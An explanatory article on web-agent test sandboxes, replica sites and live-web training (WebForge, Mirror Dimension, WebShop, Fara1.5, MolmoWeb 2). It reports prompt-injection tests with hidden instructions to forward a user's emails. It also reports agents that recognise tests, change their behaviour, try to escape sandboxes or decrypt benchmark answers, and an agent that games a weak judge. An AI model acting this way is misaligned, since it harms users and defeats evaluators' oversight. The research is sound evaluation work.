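Of the 1,260 tasks that Yuan and colleagues generated, 934 (74.1%) passed the last stage. In a trial with 210 tasks, 59.5% passed without the second planning model, and 51.4% passed when they also removed the agent that repairs the site. Because the tasks are machine-generated, discarding a quarter of them wastes only computing time rather than people's work.

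The finished sites are static files, so a researcher can run one by opening it in a browser. They keep shopping carts and form entries in the browser's local storage, as REAL does, but WebForge checks them differently. On some sites, the page calculates a code from everything the agent has done, and the agent reports this code as its answer.

Suppose the task is to book a table for four. The site could show a code after the booking, much like a confirmation number. An agent that booked for two would also get a code, but the wrong one. Nothing in the code shows that it is wrong, so the agent can't use it to find the right answer by trial and error. A language model still compares the agent's answer with the correct one, but comparing two codes is far less error-prone than judging a whole trajectory. The builders also encrypt the stored data so that agents can't read the answers in the page's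 files.

### Seven difficulty settings

WebForge sets the difficulty of a task before writing the site. Seven settings, each from 1 to 3, control how deep and wide the navigation goes, how complicated the page's controls, visuals and information are, how much reasoning or calculation the task needs, and how risky its actions are. The task's overall difficulty level limits how these settings can be combined. On a restaurant site, for example, a higher visual setting might show the free tables on a floor plan instead of in a list.

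The table shows results for five of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 61.8% | 25.9% | 6.1% | 31.3% |

The top four models' scores span about 6 points on the easiest tasks and 27 on the hardest. With 934 tasks, the margin of error on an overall score is about 3 points, a third of REAL's margin. The tasks also require agents to use visual information from the pages. Without screenshots, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score fell to 59.2%.

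Buying and booking tasks were among the hardest. The models averaged 48.3% on them, compared with 56.9% on finding and analysing information. Yuan and colleagues explain that buying and booking involve many dependent steps, so one mistake in a cart or a form can ruin the steps that follow.

Gemini 3 Pro scored only 23.1% at the highest risk setting, but the scores at this setting are all multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that it contains just 13 tasks. More tasks would be useful here, because a generated site is a safe place to test the risky actions that live benchmarks leave out.

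### Does WebForge solve the trilemma?

Yuan and colleagues say that WebForge resolves the conflict between realism, reproducibility and scale. It clearly provides reproducibility, since the files don't change, and scale, since the system can keep writing more of them, but its realism is harder to assess.

The added cookie notices and delays make the sites less sterile than WebArena's. But a rule requiring pop-ups doesn't guarantee that they appear as often as on real sites or are as awkward to close. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the planning and repair stages help tasks pass validation, which tests whether the sites work, not whether they resemble real ones.

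Validation could even make the sites less realistic. If the validating agent can't use a badly designed calendar, the task may be discarded, even though a person could use the calendar and real sites have many like it. The agent is given the solution, so it probably copes with many awkward pages, but the tasks that remain are still ones an AI agent could carry out.

According to the paper's limitations paragraph, WebForge has so far produced tests and could be extended to training data. The paragraph does not address how well a WebForge score predicts success on live sites.

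### Google's mirror dimension

Google has built a much larger imitation of the web, called Mirror Dimension, to test the agent features in its Chrome browser. In November 2026, Монахова's *Google создала «копию интернета» для обучения ИИ-агентов* reported that it had thousands of sites, while Punto Informatico's *Google crea una Internet alternativa per testare gli agenti AI* mentioned hundreds of web pages.

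Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes how Google's isolated internet works. The agent uses Chrome without a visible window, inside a container that blocks all access to the public internet. If the agent tries to open YouTube, the system intercepts the request and sends it to a local server, which returns a simulated site. The address bar still shows YouTube's real address.

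Chrome would normally block this, because attackers use the same technique to impersonate websites. Before opening a secure connection, a browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document that proves the site's identity. Google's system creates a certificate for each site on demand and signs it with an authority that Google has installed in the test browser, so Chrome accepts the imitation as genuine. The proxy in *WAREX* also intercepts encrypted pages, but it gets them from the original website, which Google's system never contacts.

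Three AI agents produce the sites. The first specifies what each site must do, such as keep items in a shopping cart or filter a list, and makes basic images. The second writes the code for a working site with several pages. The third checks for programming errors, layouts that break on different screen sizes, and missing labels for screen readers. According to Punto Informatico, people supervise the process.

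Google runs thousands of tests a day in this environment without any risk that an agent will delete real data or buy something by accident. Many of these tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to make the agent do something the user never asked for. For example, a restaurant's page might contain invisible instructions to forward the user's emails.

A simulated site doesn't have to match the original in every detail for this kind of test. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction on an imitation of YouTube has a weakness that an attacker could probably exploit elsewhere. The result is harder to interpret if the agent ignores the instruction, since the agent may have done so only because it suspected a test.

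### Agents that recognise a test

According to Europa Press, Google's engineers wanted convincing sites because an agent that finds a static page with buttons that don't work may suspect that someone is evaluating it, and sometimes changes its behaviour. Punto Informatico reports that agents have also recognised a sandbox from its address and tried to get out.

An agent could recognize REAL as a test because every site's address contains the word "evals" and the agent has to open a special page to submit its work. This probably makes little difference to whether an agent can pick the right date from a calendar. It could matter more in a test of whether the agent spends a user's money without permission, since an agent that recognizes the money is fake might be more careless, or more careful in order to look good.

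Using real addresses also has a drawback, because a model that learned a lot about YouTube in training may notice that a replica has a missing feature or an outdated menu. An invented restaurant site has no original to compare it with, so it can differ from every real booking site and still be believable. An agent able to inspect the replica's certificates would also find an unfamiliar issuer, which is another possible clue that the site isn't real.

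Even perfectly realistic websites wouldn't remove every clue that a task is a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information on the web, and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp uses the real web, so the clue must have come from something other than a fake-looking site, such as the questions. A strangely specific request could also give away a test on a flawless copy of OpenTable.

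Realistic tasks are therefore as important as realistic sites for finding out how an agent behaves. WebForge's sites may not contain hints about the task, but few real websites require visitors to report a code calculated from everything they have done there.

### Predicting the next page

Another approach does without a website altogether. A language model reads the current page and the agent's action, then writes the page that would probably come next. In the notation used for WebArena, a model M takes the place of the site's own code and predicts only what the agent would see:

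predicted oₜ₊₁ = M(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

When a model simulates the site, nobody has to write or host one, and the agent can try any action, including ones that would be irreversible in reality. But the model has no access to the site's hidden state, such as which tables are free on Saturday. It has to make up these details, and they may change if the agent leaves the page and comes back.

Such errors accumulate. If each predicted page has a 95% chance of being free of errors that matter to the task, and errors are independent, a ten-step attempt has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no such errors. An agent trained this way could also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by pressing Confirm on an incomplete form because the model tends to predict a success message. A generated site can have faulty booking logic too, but it usually makes the same mistake every time,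 so a developer can find and fix it.

Prediction is more promising for planning, where an agent only has to look a step or two ahead. Before it clicks Confirm, an agent could use a model to predict the result and choose a different action if the prediction looks bad. Once the agent acts, the live or simulated site supplies the actual next page, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry over into the rest of the attempt. Garg and colleagues cite research of this kind, which treats a language model as a "world model" of the internet, among the attempts to improve agents through planning.

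### What more sites can't supply

Generating sites with AI deals well with three of the problems that have held back sandboxes. The sites are cheap to build, developers can have as many as they need, and resetting one takes almost no time. Three other problems remain.

One difficulty is reproducing what happens behind the page. A real booking can involve a reservation system, a payment company, a fraud check and a confirmation email, any of which can fail or conflict with the others. A site that keeps its data in the browser has none of these. REAL has both a booking site and an email site, but Garg and colleagues leave tasks that span several applications to future work. An AI system could also write a server and a database, but each attempt at a task would then need its own copy of both, which would remove some of the advantage in cost and speed.

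Replicas also lack other users. For a restaurant booking site, a developer could write a program that plays the other diners and books tables at random. If the program used the same sequence of random numbers each time, the agent would face the same competition on every attempt, so the test could remain repeatable. But the developer would still have to decide how many diners there are and what they do, and only the owner of a real booking site has good data on that.

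The third problem is variety. WebForge can produce hundreds of sites, but the same few models write all of them and may repeat the same habits, such as a favourite style of menu or calendar. If results on any two of the sites have a correlation of ρ because of these shared habits, then n generated sites tell a researcher about as much about websites in general as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

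If the correlation between sites were only 0.05, 934 sites would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and so would 10,000. The 0.05 is just an illustration, but correlation between sites is why using several different generators, or copying designs from many real sites, could help more than producing more sites with the same system. WebForge uses real sites as design references, which should help somewhat.

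The builders offer different kinds of evidence that their sites are realistic:

| Environment | Evidence of realism | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | The sites copy the layout and functions of named websites, and people complete 96% of the tasks | Whether agents would fail at the same points on the originals |
| WebForge | The sites use real images and data, and an AI agent checks that each task can be completed | Whether the designs and disturbances are typical of the web |
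| Mirror Dimension | The sites appear at real addresses, AI agents audit them and people supervise | How closely the sites behave like the originals, and how often agents still notice |

Most of this evidence shows that the sites work or look plausible. Developers could test a replica's accuracy more directly by performing the same harmless actions on the original and the copy, such as searching for a table and changing the party size, and counting how often the resulting pages match. A generated site has no original, so its developers can only compare a collection of generated pages with a collection of real ones, for instance to check whether they are similarly long and cluttered. They could start with the real pages recorded in Mind2Web.

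## Does practice in a sandbox carry over to real sites, and what does training on live sites add?

A more direct test of an imitation website is to train an agent there and measure how much of its skill carries over to the real site, which researchers call transfer. A Princeton group tested for transfer in 2022 with a simulated shop, and few studies have done so since.

### A shop with 1.18 million products

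For *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a shop from 1,181,436 products scraped from Amazon. It has only four kinds of page: a search page, a list of results, a product page and a page of further details. An agent can type a search or click a button, and the attempt ends when it clicks Buy. The same search always returns the same results.

Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 instructions, each for a product that the researchers showed them. One asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than $90. A program compares the agent's purchase with the instruction and calculates a reward:

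reward = match in product type × (requested attributes found + requested options selected + 1 if the price is low enough) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys suitable sneakers but doesn't select the colour gets a reward of 3/4, and only a reward of 1 counts as a success.

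The researchers trained one agent to imitate about 1,000 human shopping sessions and gave a second version extra practice in the shop through reinforcement learning. They then ran both on Amazon and eBay with no further training. For comparison, they also tried a fixed rule that searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result. These are the success rates:

| | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
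|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| People | 59.6% (best workers) | 65% | 40% |

The agents lost only 2 to 4 points on Amazon and about 8 on eBay. People also found the eBay tasks harder. eBay doesn't allow some of the products, such as food, and its search engine sometimes returned nothing for long queries.

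The fixed rule did twice as well on Amazon as in WebShop, probably because Amazon has a better search engine. This cut the trained agents' lead over the rule from about 19 points to between 6 and 8. With only 100 live tasks, a lead that small could be luck. Their lead in average reward was much clearer. The agent with extra practice averaged 65.9 out of 100, while the rule averaged 45.8.

That practice also seems to have taught the agent to neglect product options, a habit that carried over to the real shops. After reinforcement learning, its average session in WebShop shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8, and its score for selecting the right options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. It also scored lower for options on the real shops than the agent that had only imitated people, with 47.0 versus 53.7 on Amazon and 39.5 versus 52.3 on eBay. Partial credit may explain this, since an agent that buys a suitable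 product without choosing the options still gets much of the reward.

However, the agents saw Amazon's products only on plain WebShop pages. At each step, a program downloaded the Amazon page and put details such as the title, price and options into WebShop's layout. The program then turned the agent's choice into the address of the next Amazon page, but it did not send option selections or the click on Buy to Amazon, so the agent never reached a real checkout.

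The test therefore shows that the agents could cope with new products and another search engine, but not whether they could have found the search box on Amazon's page or closed a pop-up. The live scores may also be slightly too high, because people graded those runs. When Yao and colleagues regraded 100 of their best workers' WebShop sessions by hand, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9.

### From a copy to the original

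More recent studies often measure transfer from one sandbox to another. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares a small agent trained on raw AI-generated sites with one trained on generated sites that had passed verification. The second agent's success rate was 16.5 points higher on MiniWoB++, 14.2 points higher on WebShop and 6.2 points higher on WebArena-style tasks. The gains were largest where the test sites were structured like the training sites. The second agent's training also used a different reward scheme, so verification may not explain the whole improvement.

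Developers who want an agent's skills to transfer to live sites usually try to make the training sites more realistic, for example by adding pop-ups and delays, as Yuan and colleagues do. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 uses screenshots of a real site to rebuild it as a working program, with scripts that reset it. Greater realism is a reason to expect transfer, but measuring it requires a test on live sites.

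*WebHarbor* trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on its 153 rebuilt sites and tested it on live benchmarks. It describes the results as competitive with those of leading open-source agents, so practice on rebuilt sites can produce a useful agent for the live web. But those other agents differ in their starting models and training data, so the comparison can't show how much skill the agent lost in moving from rebuilt sites to live ones.

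The best-controlled recent test is by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, a report on a family of Microsoft agents that work from screenshots. They built replicas of four WebVoyager sites: Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face. An agent based on GPT-5.4 carried out tasks on the replicas, and a model with 9 billion parameters learned to imitate it. A control model had only a small amount of training data, all from other sites. The researchers then tested both on the live originals:

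| Live site | Control | With training on replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

Unlike the WebShop agents, this model had to work with the real pages, including advertisements, delays and layouts that differed from the replicas. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 tasks, so training on the replicas added about 15 successes. That gain is just outside the margin of error for two separate samples, but the model improved on all four sites, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

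The model trained on replicas also had more training data than the control, so some of its gain could have come from the extra examples, regardless of which sites GPT-5.4 had produced them on. A third model, trained on the same number of examples from the live sites, would have shown how much is lost by training on replicas instead. The experiment also covers only training on copies of the target sites, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on a copy of OpenTable could use a restaurant's own booking page.

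### Search without the live web

The clearest claim of full transfer is for DR Tulu 2, an agent that answers research questions by querying a search engine and reading the results, without clicking on websites. According to *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained it entirely on pages collected in advance and saw no performance gap when it searched the live web. Across ten benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier open agent of its kind by an average of 9.7 points.

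In Ai2's experiments, search fees came to $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web, about 260 times as much. These fees exclude other costs, such as computing. The average wait for searches was 0.8 seconds per attempt in simulation and 186 seconds on the live web.

This kind of environment is much easier to imitate than a booking site. The agent sends a query and receives text, which a local program can supply from saved copies of real documents. The program doesn't have to respond to clicks on a calendar or remember a reservation. So the result is good evidence that simulation can work when the agent sees the same kind of content through the same simple interface, but weaker evidence that it can work for agents that have to operate pages.

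### Where real-site data comes from

Developers who want agents to learn from real websites have four main sources of data. The first is paid demonstrations. The first version of MolmoWeb, an open web agent from the same institute, came with about 30,000 recordings of human tasks, according to VentureBeat. Such recordings can include people's mistakes. For WebShop, Yao and colleagues paid 70 cents per completed session and selected workers with a qualifying test. Even among the best workers, whom they called experts, individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. The less successful workers were often impatient and bought the first product they clicked on, and an agent trained on such sessions may learn to do the same.

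Another AI agent can provide demonstrations more cheaply. The pipeline behind Fara-7B, the predecessor of Fara1.5, produced checked trajectories from live websites for about $1 per task. For Fara1.5, Awadallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to provide the demonstrations and kept a run only if judge models found that the agent had completed the task, worked efficiently, and asked the user before irreversible steps.

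This data depends on what the teacher agent can do. If it can't use a certain kind of calendar, few examples of using one will pass the checks. The teacher, GPT-5.4, can also sometimes skip a site's search form by writing a complicated web address that already contains all the filters. The researchers blocked this shortcut because smaller models find it hard to copy, and because they wanted examples of an agent using the page.

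A third source of training data is the agent's own attempts, scored by a judge model. Unlike a teacher's polished runs, these include the agent's mistakes, but collecting them takes many browser sessions, and their usefulness depends on the quality of the judge.

Finally, a company with a web agent on the market could learn from its customers' sessions. The sessions would show what people really ask for, in accounts with years of history, but they could expose messages, addresses and payment details. Removing names may not be enough, because a sequence of bookings and searches can identify someone. The sessions would also be biased, since customers soon stop asking for things the agent does badly. And they often wouldn't show whether the agent succeeded, because a customer who closes the window may be satisfied or have given up.

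### How MolmoWeb 2 learned on live sites

MolmoWeb 2 combines demonstrations with practice on live websites. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (December 2026) describes three versions, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. One example request resembles the restaurant errand but doesn't include booking. The agent has to find two places in Seattle's Capitol Hill with a table for four on Saturday at 7 p.m., then compare their food, prices and ratings.

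At each step, the agent receives the instruction, a text record of its last 30 actions and a screenshot of the current page, according to yoon731's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. The agent then writes a short thought and chooses one action, such as a click at certain coordinates.

Training began with two stages of imitation. The dataset has about 34,000 trajectories and covers more websites than the data for the first MolmoWeb. It adds tasks that span several sites and examples of harmful requests to refuse. The developers also used a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to retry tasks that their original data-generating agent had struggled with.

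These stages matter because an agent learns little from tasks it never completes. The first MolmoWeb, for example, was trained without reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. Its larger version completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with one attempt each and 60.5% with four, according to Ai2's *MolmoWeb 8B* page. If every task had offered the same 35.3% chance, four independent attempts would have solved about 82% of them. The actual figure was lower because the agent completed some tasks only occasionally and others hardly ever. Reinforcement learning can make it more reliable on the tasks it completes occasionally.

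MolmoWeb 2 then attempted about 20,000 tasks on live sites, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The developers changed two parts of the usual procedure to make this affordable:

- **Training without waiting.** Suppose seven browser sessions finish in three minutes and an eighth takes twelve. Normally, the model can't learn from the first seven until the last one ends. MolmoWeb 2 learns from completed attempts while others are still running, which made each training step about three times faster. The drawback of this approach is that a slow attempt may come from a slightly outdated version of the model.
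- **One call to the judge.** Many judges examine each screenshot in a separate call. MolmoWeb 2's judge reads the whole attempt at once. If the agent tried each of the 20,000 tasks eight times, with 30 screenshots per attempt, this would reduce 4.8 million calls to 160,000.

The table shows results for the largest version and two other models. The comparison scores come from yoon731 and Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026).

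| | Online-Mind2Web | Odysseys (every requirement met) |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb 2 after imitation | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| MolmoWeb 2 after live practice | 75.3% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8% | 44.5% |

The 10.5-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is unlikely to be due to chance. The 8.2-point gain on Odysseys is less certain because the benchmark has only 200 tasks. With two separate samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 points, though testing both versions on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

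After imitation, MolmoWeb 2 scored about 6 points below GLM-5.3-Flash, which had produced some of its training data. After live practice, it scored almost 5 points above GLM-5.3-Flash. A model has little way to outdo its teacher by imitation alone, but it can find better methods by practising. On WebVoyager, however, GLM-5.3-Flash stayed slightly ahead, with 95.4% to MolmoWeb 2's 94.2%.

As yoon731 points out, an appendix to MolmoWeb 2's technical report gives lower scores for the same model, 63.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 34.5% on Odysseys. Both are below the main scores from before live practice. yoon731 suspects that the developers used different evaluation settings. If so, the settings can affect a score more than the live practice did, and the reported gain is meaningful only if the developers tested both versions in the same way. Their announcement presents the scores as a direct before-and-after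 comparison.

### Was the live web the reason?

The later version of MolmoWeb 2 differed from the earlier one in at least three ways: it had attempted thousands of additional tasks, learned by trial and error instead of imitation, and done so on live sites. The before-and-after scores show the combined effect of these changes, so they don't show that the same amount of practice on replicas would have helped less.

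Fara1.5 learned entirely by imitation, without reinforcement learning, yet its largest version scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web, only 3 points below MolmoWeb 2. Both models have 27 billion parameters and start from Qwen3.5 models. The two developers used different judge models, so it is uncertain which agent is better.

Better demonstrations can also help more than live practice did here. Fara-7B, which learned by imitating agents on live sites, scored 34.1%, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Fara1.5 scored 63.4%. For Fara1.5, Awadallah and colleagues improved the teacher, the checks and the underlying model, and added replicas, so no single change explains the 29-point increase. But the comparison shows that agents can improve a lot on real websites without practising on them.

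A fairer experiment would have two copies of one model practise, one on live sites and the other on replicas of those sites, with the same tasks, number of attempts and judge. It would then test both on live sites that neither had visited. Training a third copy on more demonstrations instead would show whether practice was better than further imitation.

The researchers would also have to decide what counts as equal practice. If attempts on replicas cost a tenth as much as attempts on live sites, the same budget would buy ten times as many. Live practice could then teach less per dollar even if each attempt taught more. The comparison should also include the cost of building the replicas, especially if the agent needs hundreds of them.

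Live sites have plausible advantages for training, especially their variety. That variety should most help agents meant to use many unfamiliar sites. For an agent that works only in one company's software, training on a good replica may be enough.

### When the judge rewards a mistake

Random errors by a judge model do little harm in training. If the judge's errors are random and it is right 85% of the time on both successes and failures, the average reward is 0.85 for a success and 0.15 for a failure, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.70. The agent still earns more on average for succeeding, so it learns in the right direction but needs more attempts.

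Consistent errors by the judge are more dangerous. Suppose an agent tries eight times to find a table for four. It succeeds twice, and once it reports a table for two without checking the party size. If the judge passes all three, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO's group comparison then gives each of the three an advantage of about +1.29, so training encourages the careless attempt as strongly as the two good ones. If the judge always accepts this mistake, and making it is easier than doing the task, the agent will make it more often.

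Yang and colleagues' agent learned to get high scores from a weak judge in this way, and MolmoWeb 2 may have a milder form of the same problem. GPT-6 Luna provided its rewards in training and, according to Le Fil IA, also judged its runs on Online-Mind2Web. If the agent learned to produce runs that this judge overrates, its score could rise by more than its ability. MolmoWeb 2 also improved on Odysseys, which scores each requirement separately, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Human grading of runs from before and after live practice would be a better check.

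Imitation limits this problem but doesn't remove it. If a judge wrongly approves one of GPT-5.4's runs, the student model gets one bad example, but it isn't then rewarded each time it repeats the mistake over thousands of new attempts.

On Fara1.5's six training replicas, which include an email site and a calendar, a program compares the database before and after each run and lists every changed row. A judge model then decides whether these are the changes the task required. Awadallah and colleagues found this method more accurate than judging live runs, and they prefer a replica whenever they can build the task there.

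### Thousands of visits to the same sites

Practice on live sites also affects their owners. If each attempt took ten steps, training Yang and colleagues' agent would have involved more than half a million actions on other people's websites. This would hardly be noticeable if it were spread over thousands of sites, but it could slow down a few small ones, distort their visitor statistics and use up paid advertising if it were concentrated there.

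Heavy traffic can also harm the training. If a site starts blocking the agent halfway through, later attempts fail even when the agent does everything right. The agent may then learn to avoid a good method because it was using that method when the block began. Developers can separate blocked runs from ordinary failures and limit visits to each site, but both measures reduce how much practice the agent gets.

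Researchers who use live sites also have to keep the agent away from actions with real consequences. When Awadallah and colleagues collected data on live sites, a second AI model played the user and answered the agent's questions. Before each answer, a filter checked whether the question was leading towards a real login, message, purchase or final booking step. If so, the software stopped the run and discarded it.

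Like the recorded corpora, the live data therefore lacks the final steps of many tasks, so the Fara1.5 developers used their replicas to supply them. Trajectories from the open web made up 60% of the training data, and those from replicas made up about 13%.

Their tests suggest that practice on the open web is a poor substitute for practice on the replicas. Fara-7B, trained only on open websites, completed 18.8% of new tasks on the six replicas. The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara1.5, which had trained on those replicas, completed 71.8%. Some of this difference arose because the developers had taught Fara-7B never to take an irreversible step. It may have been able to send an email but stopped before clicking Send.
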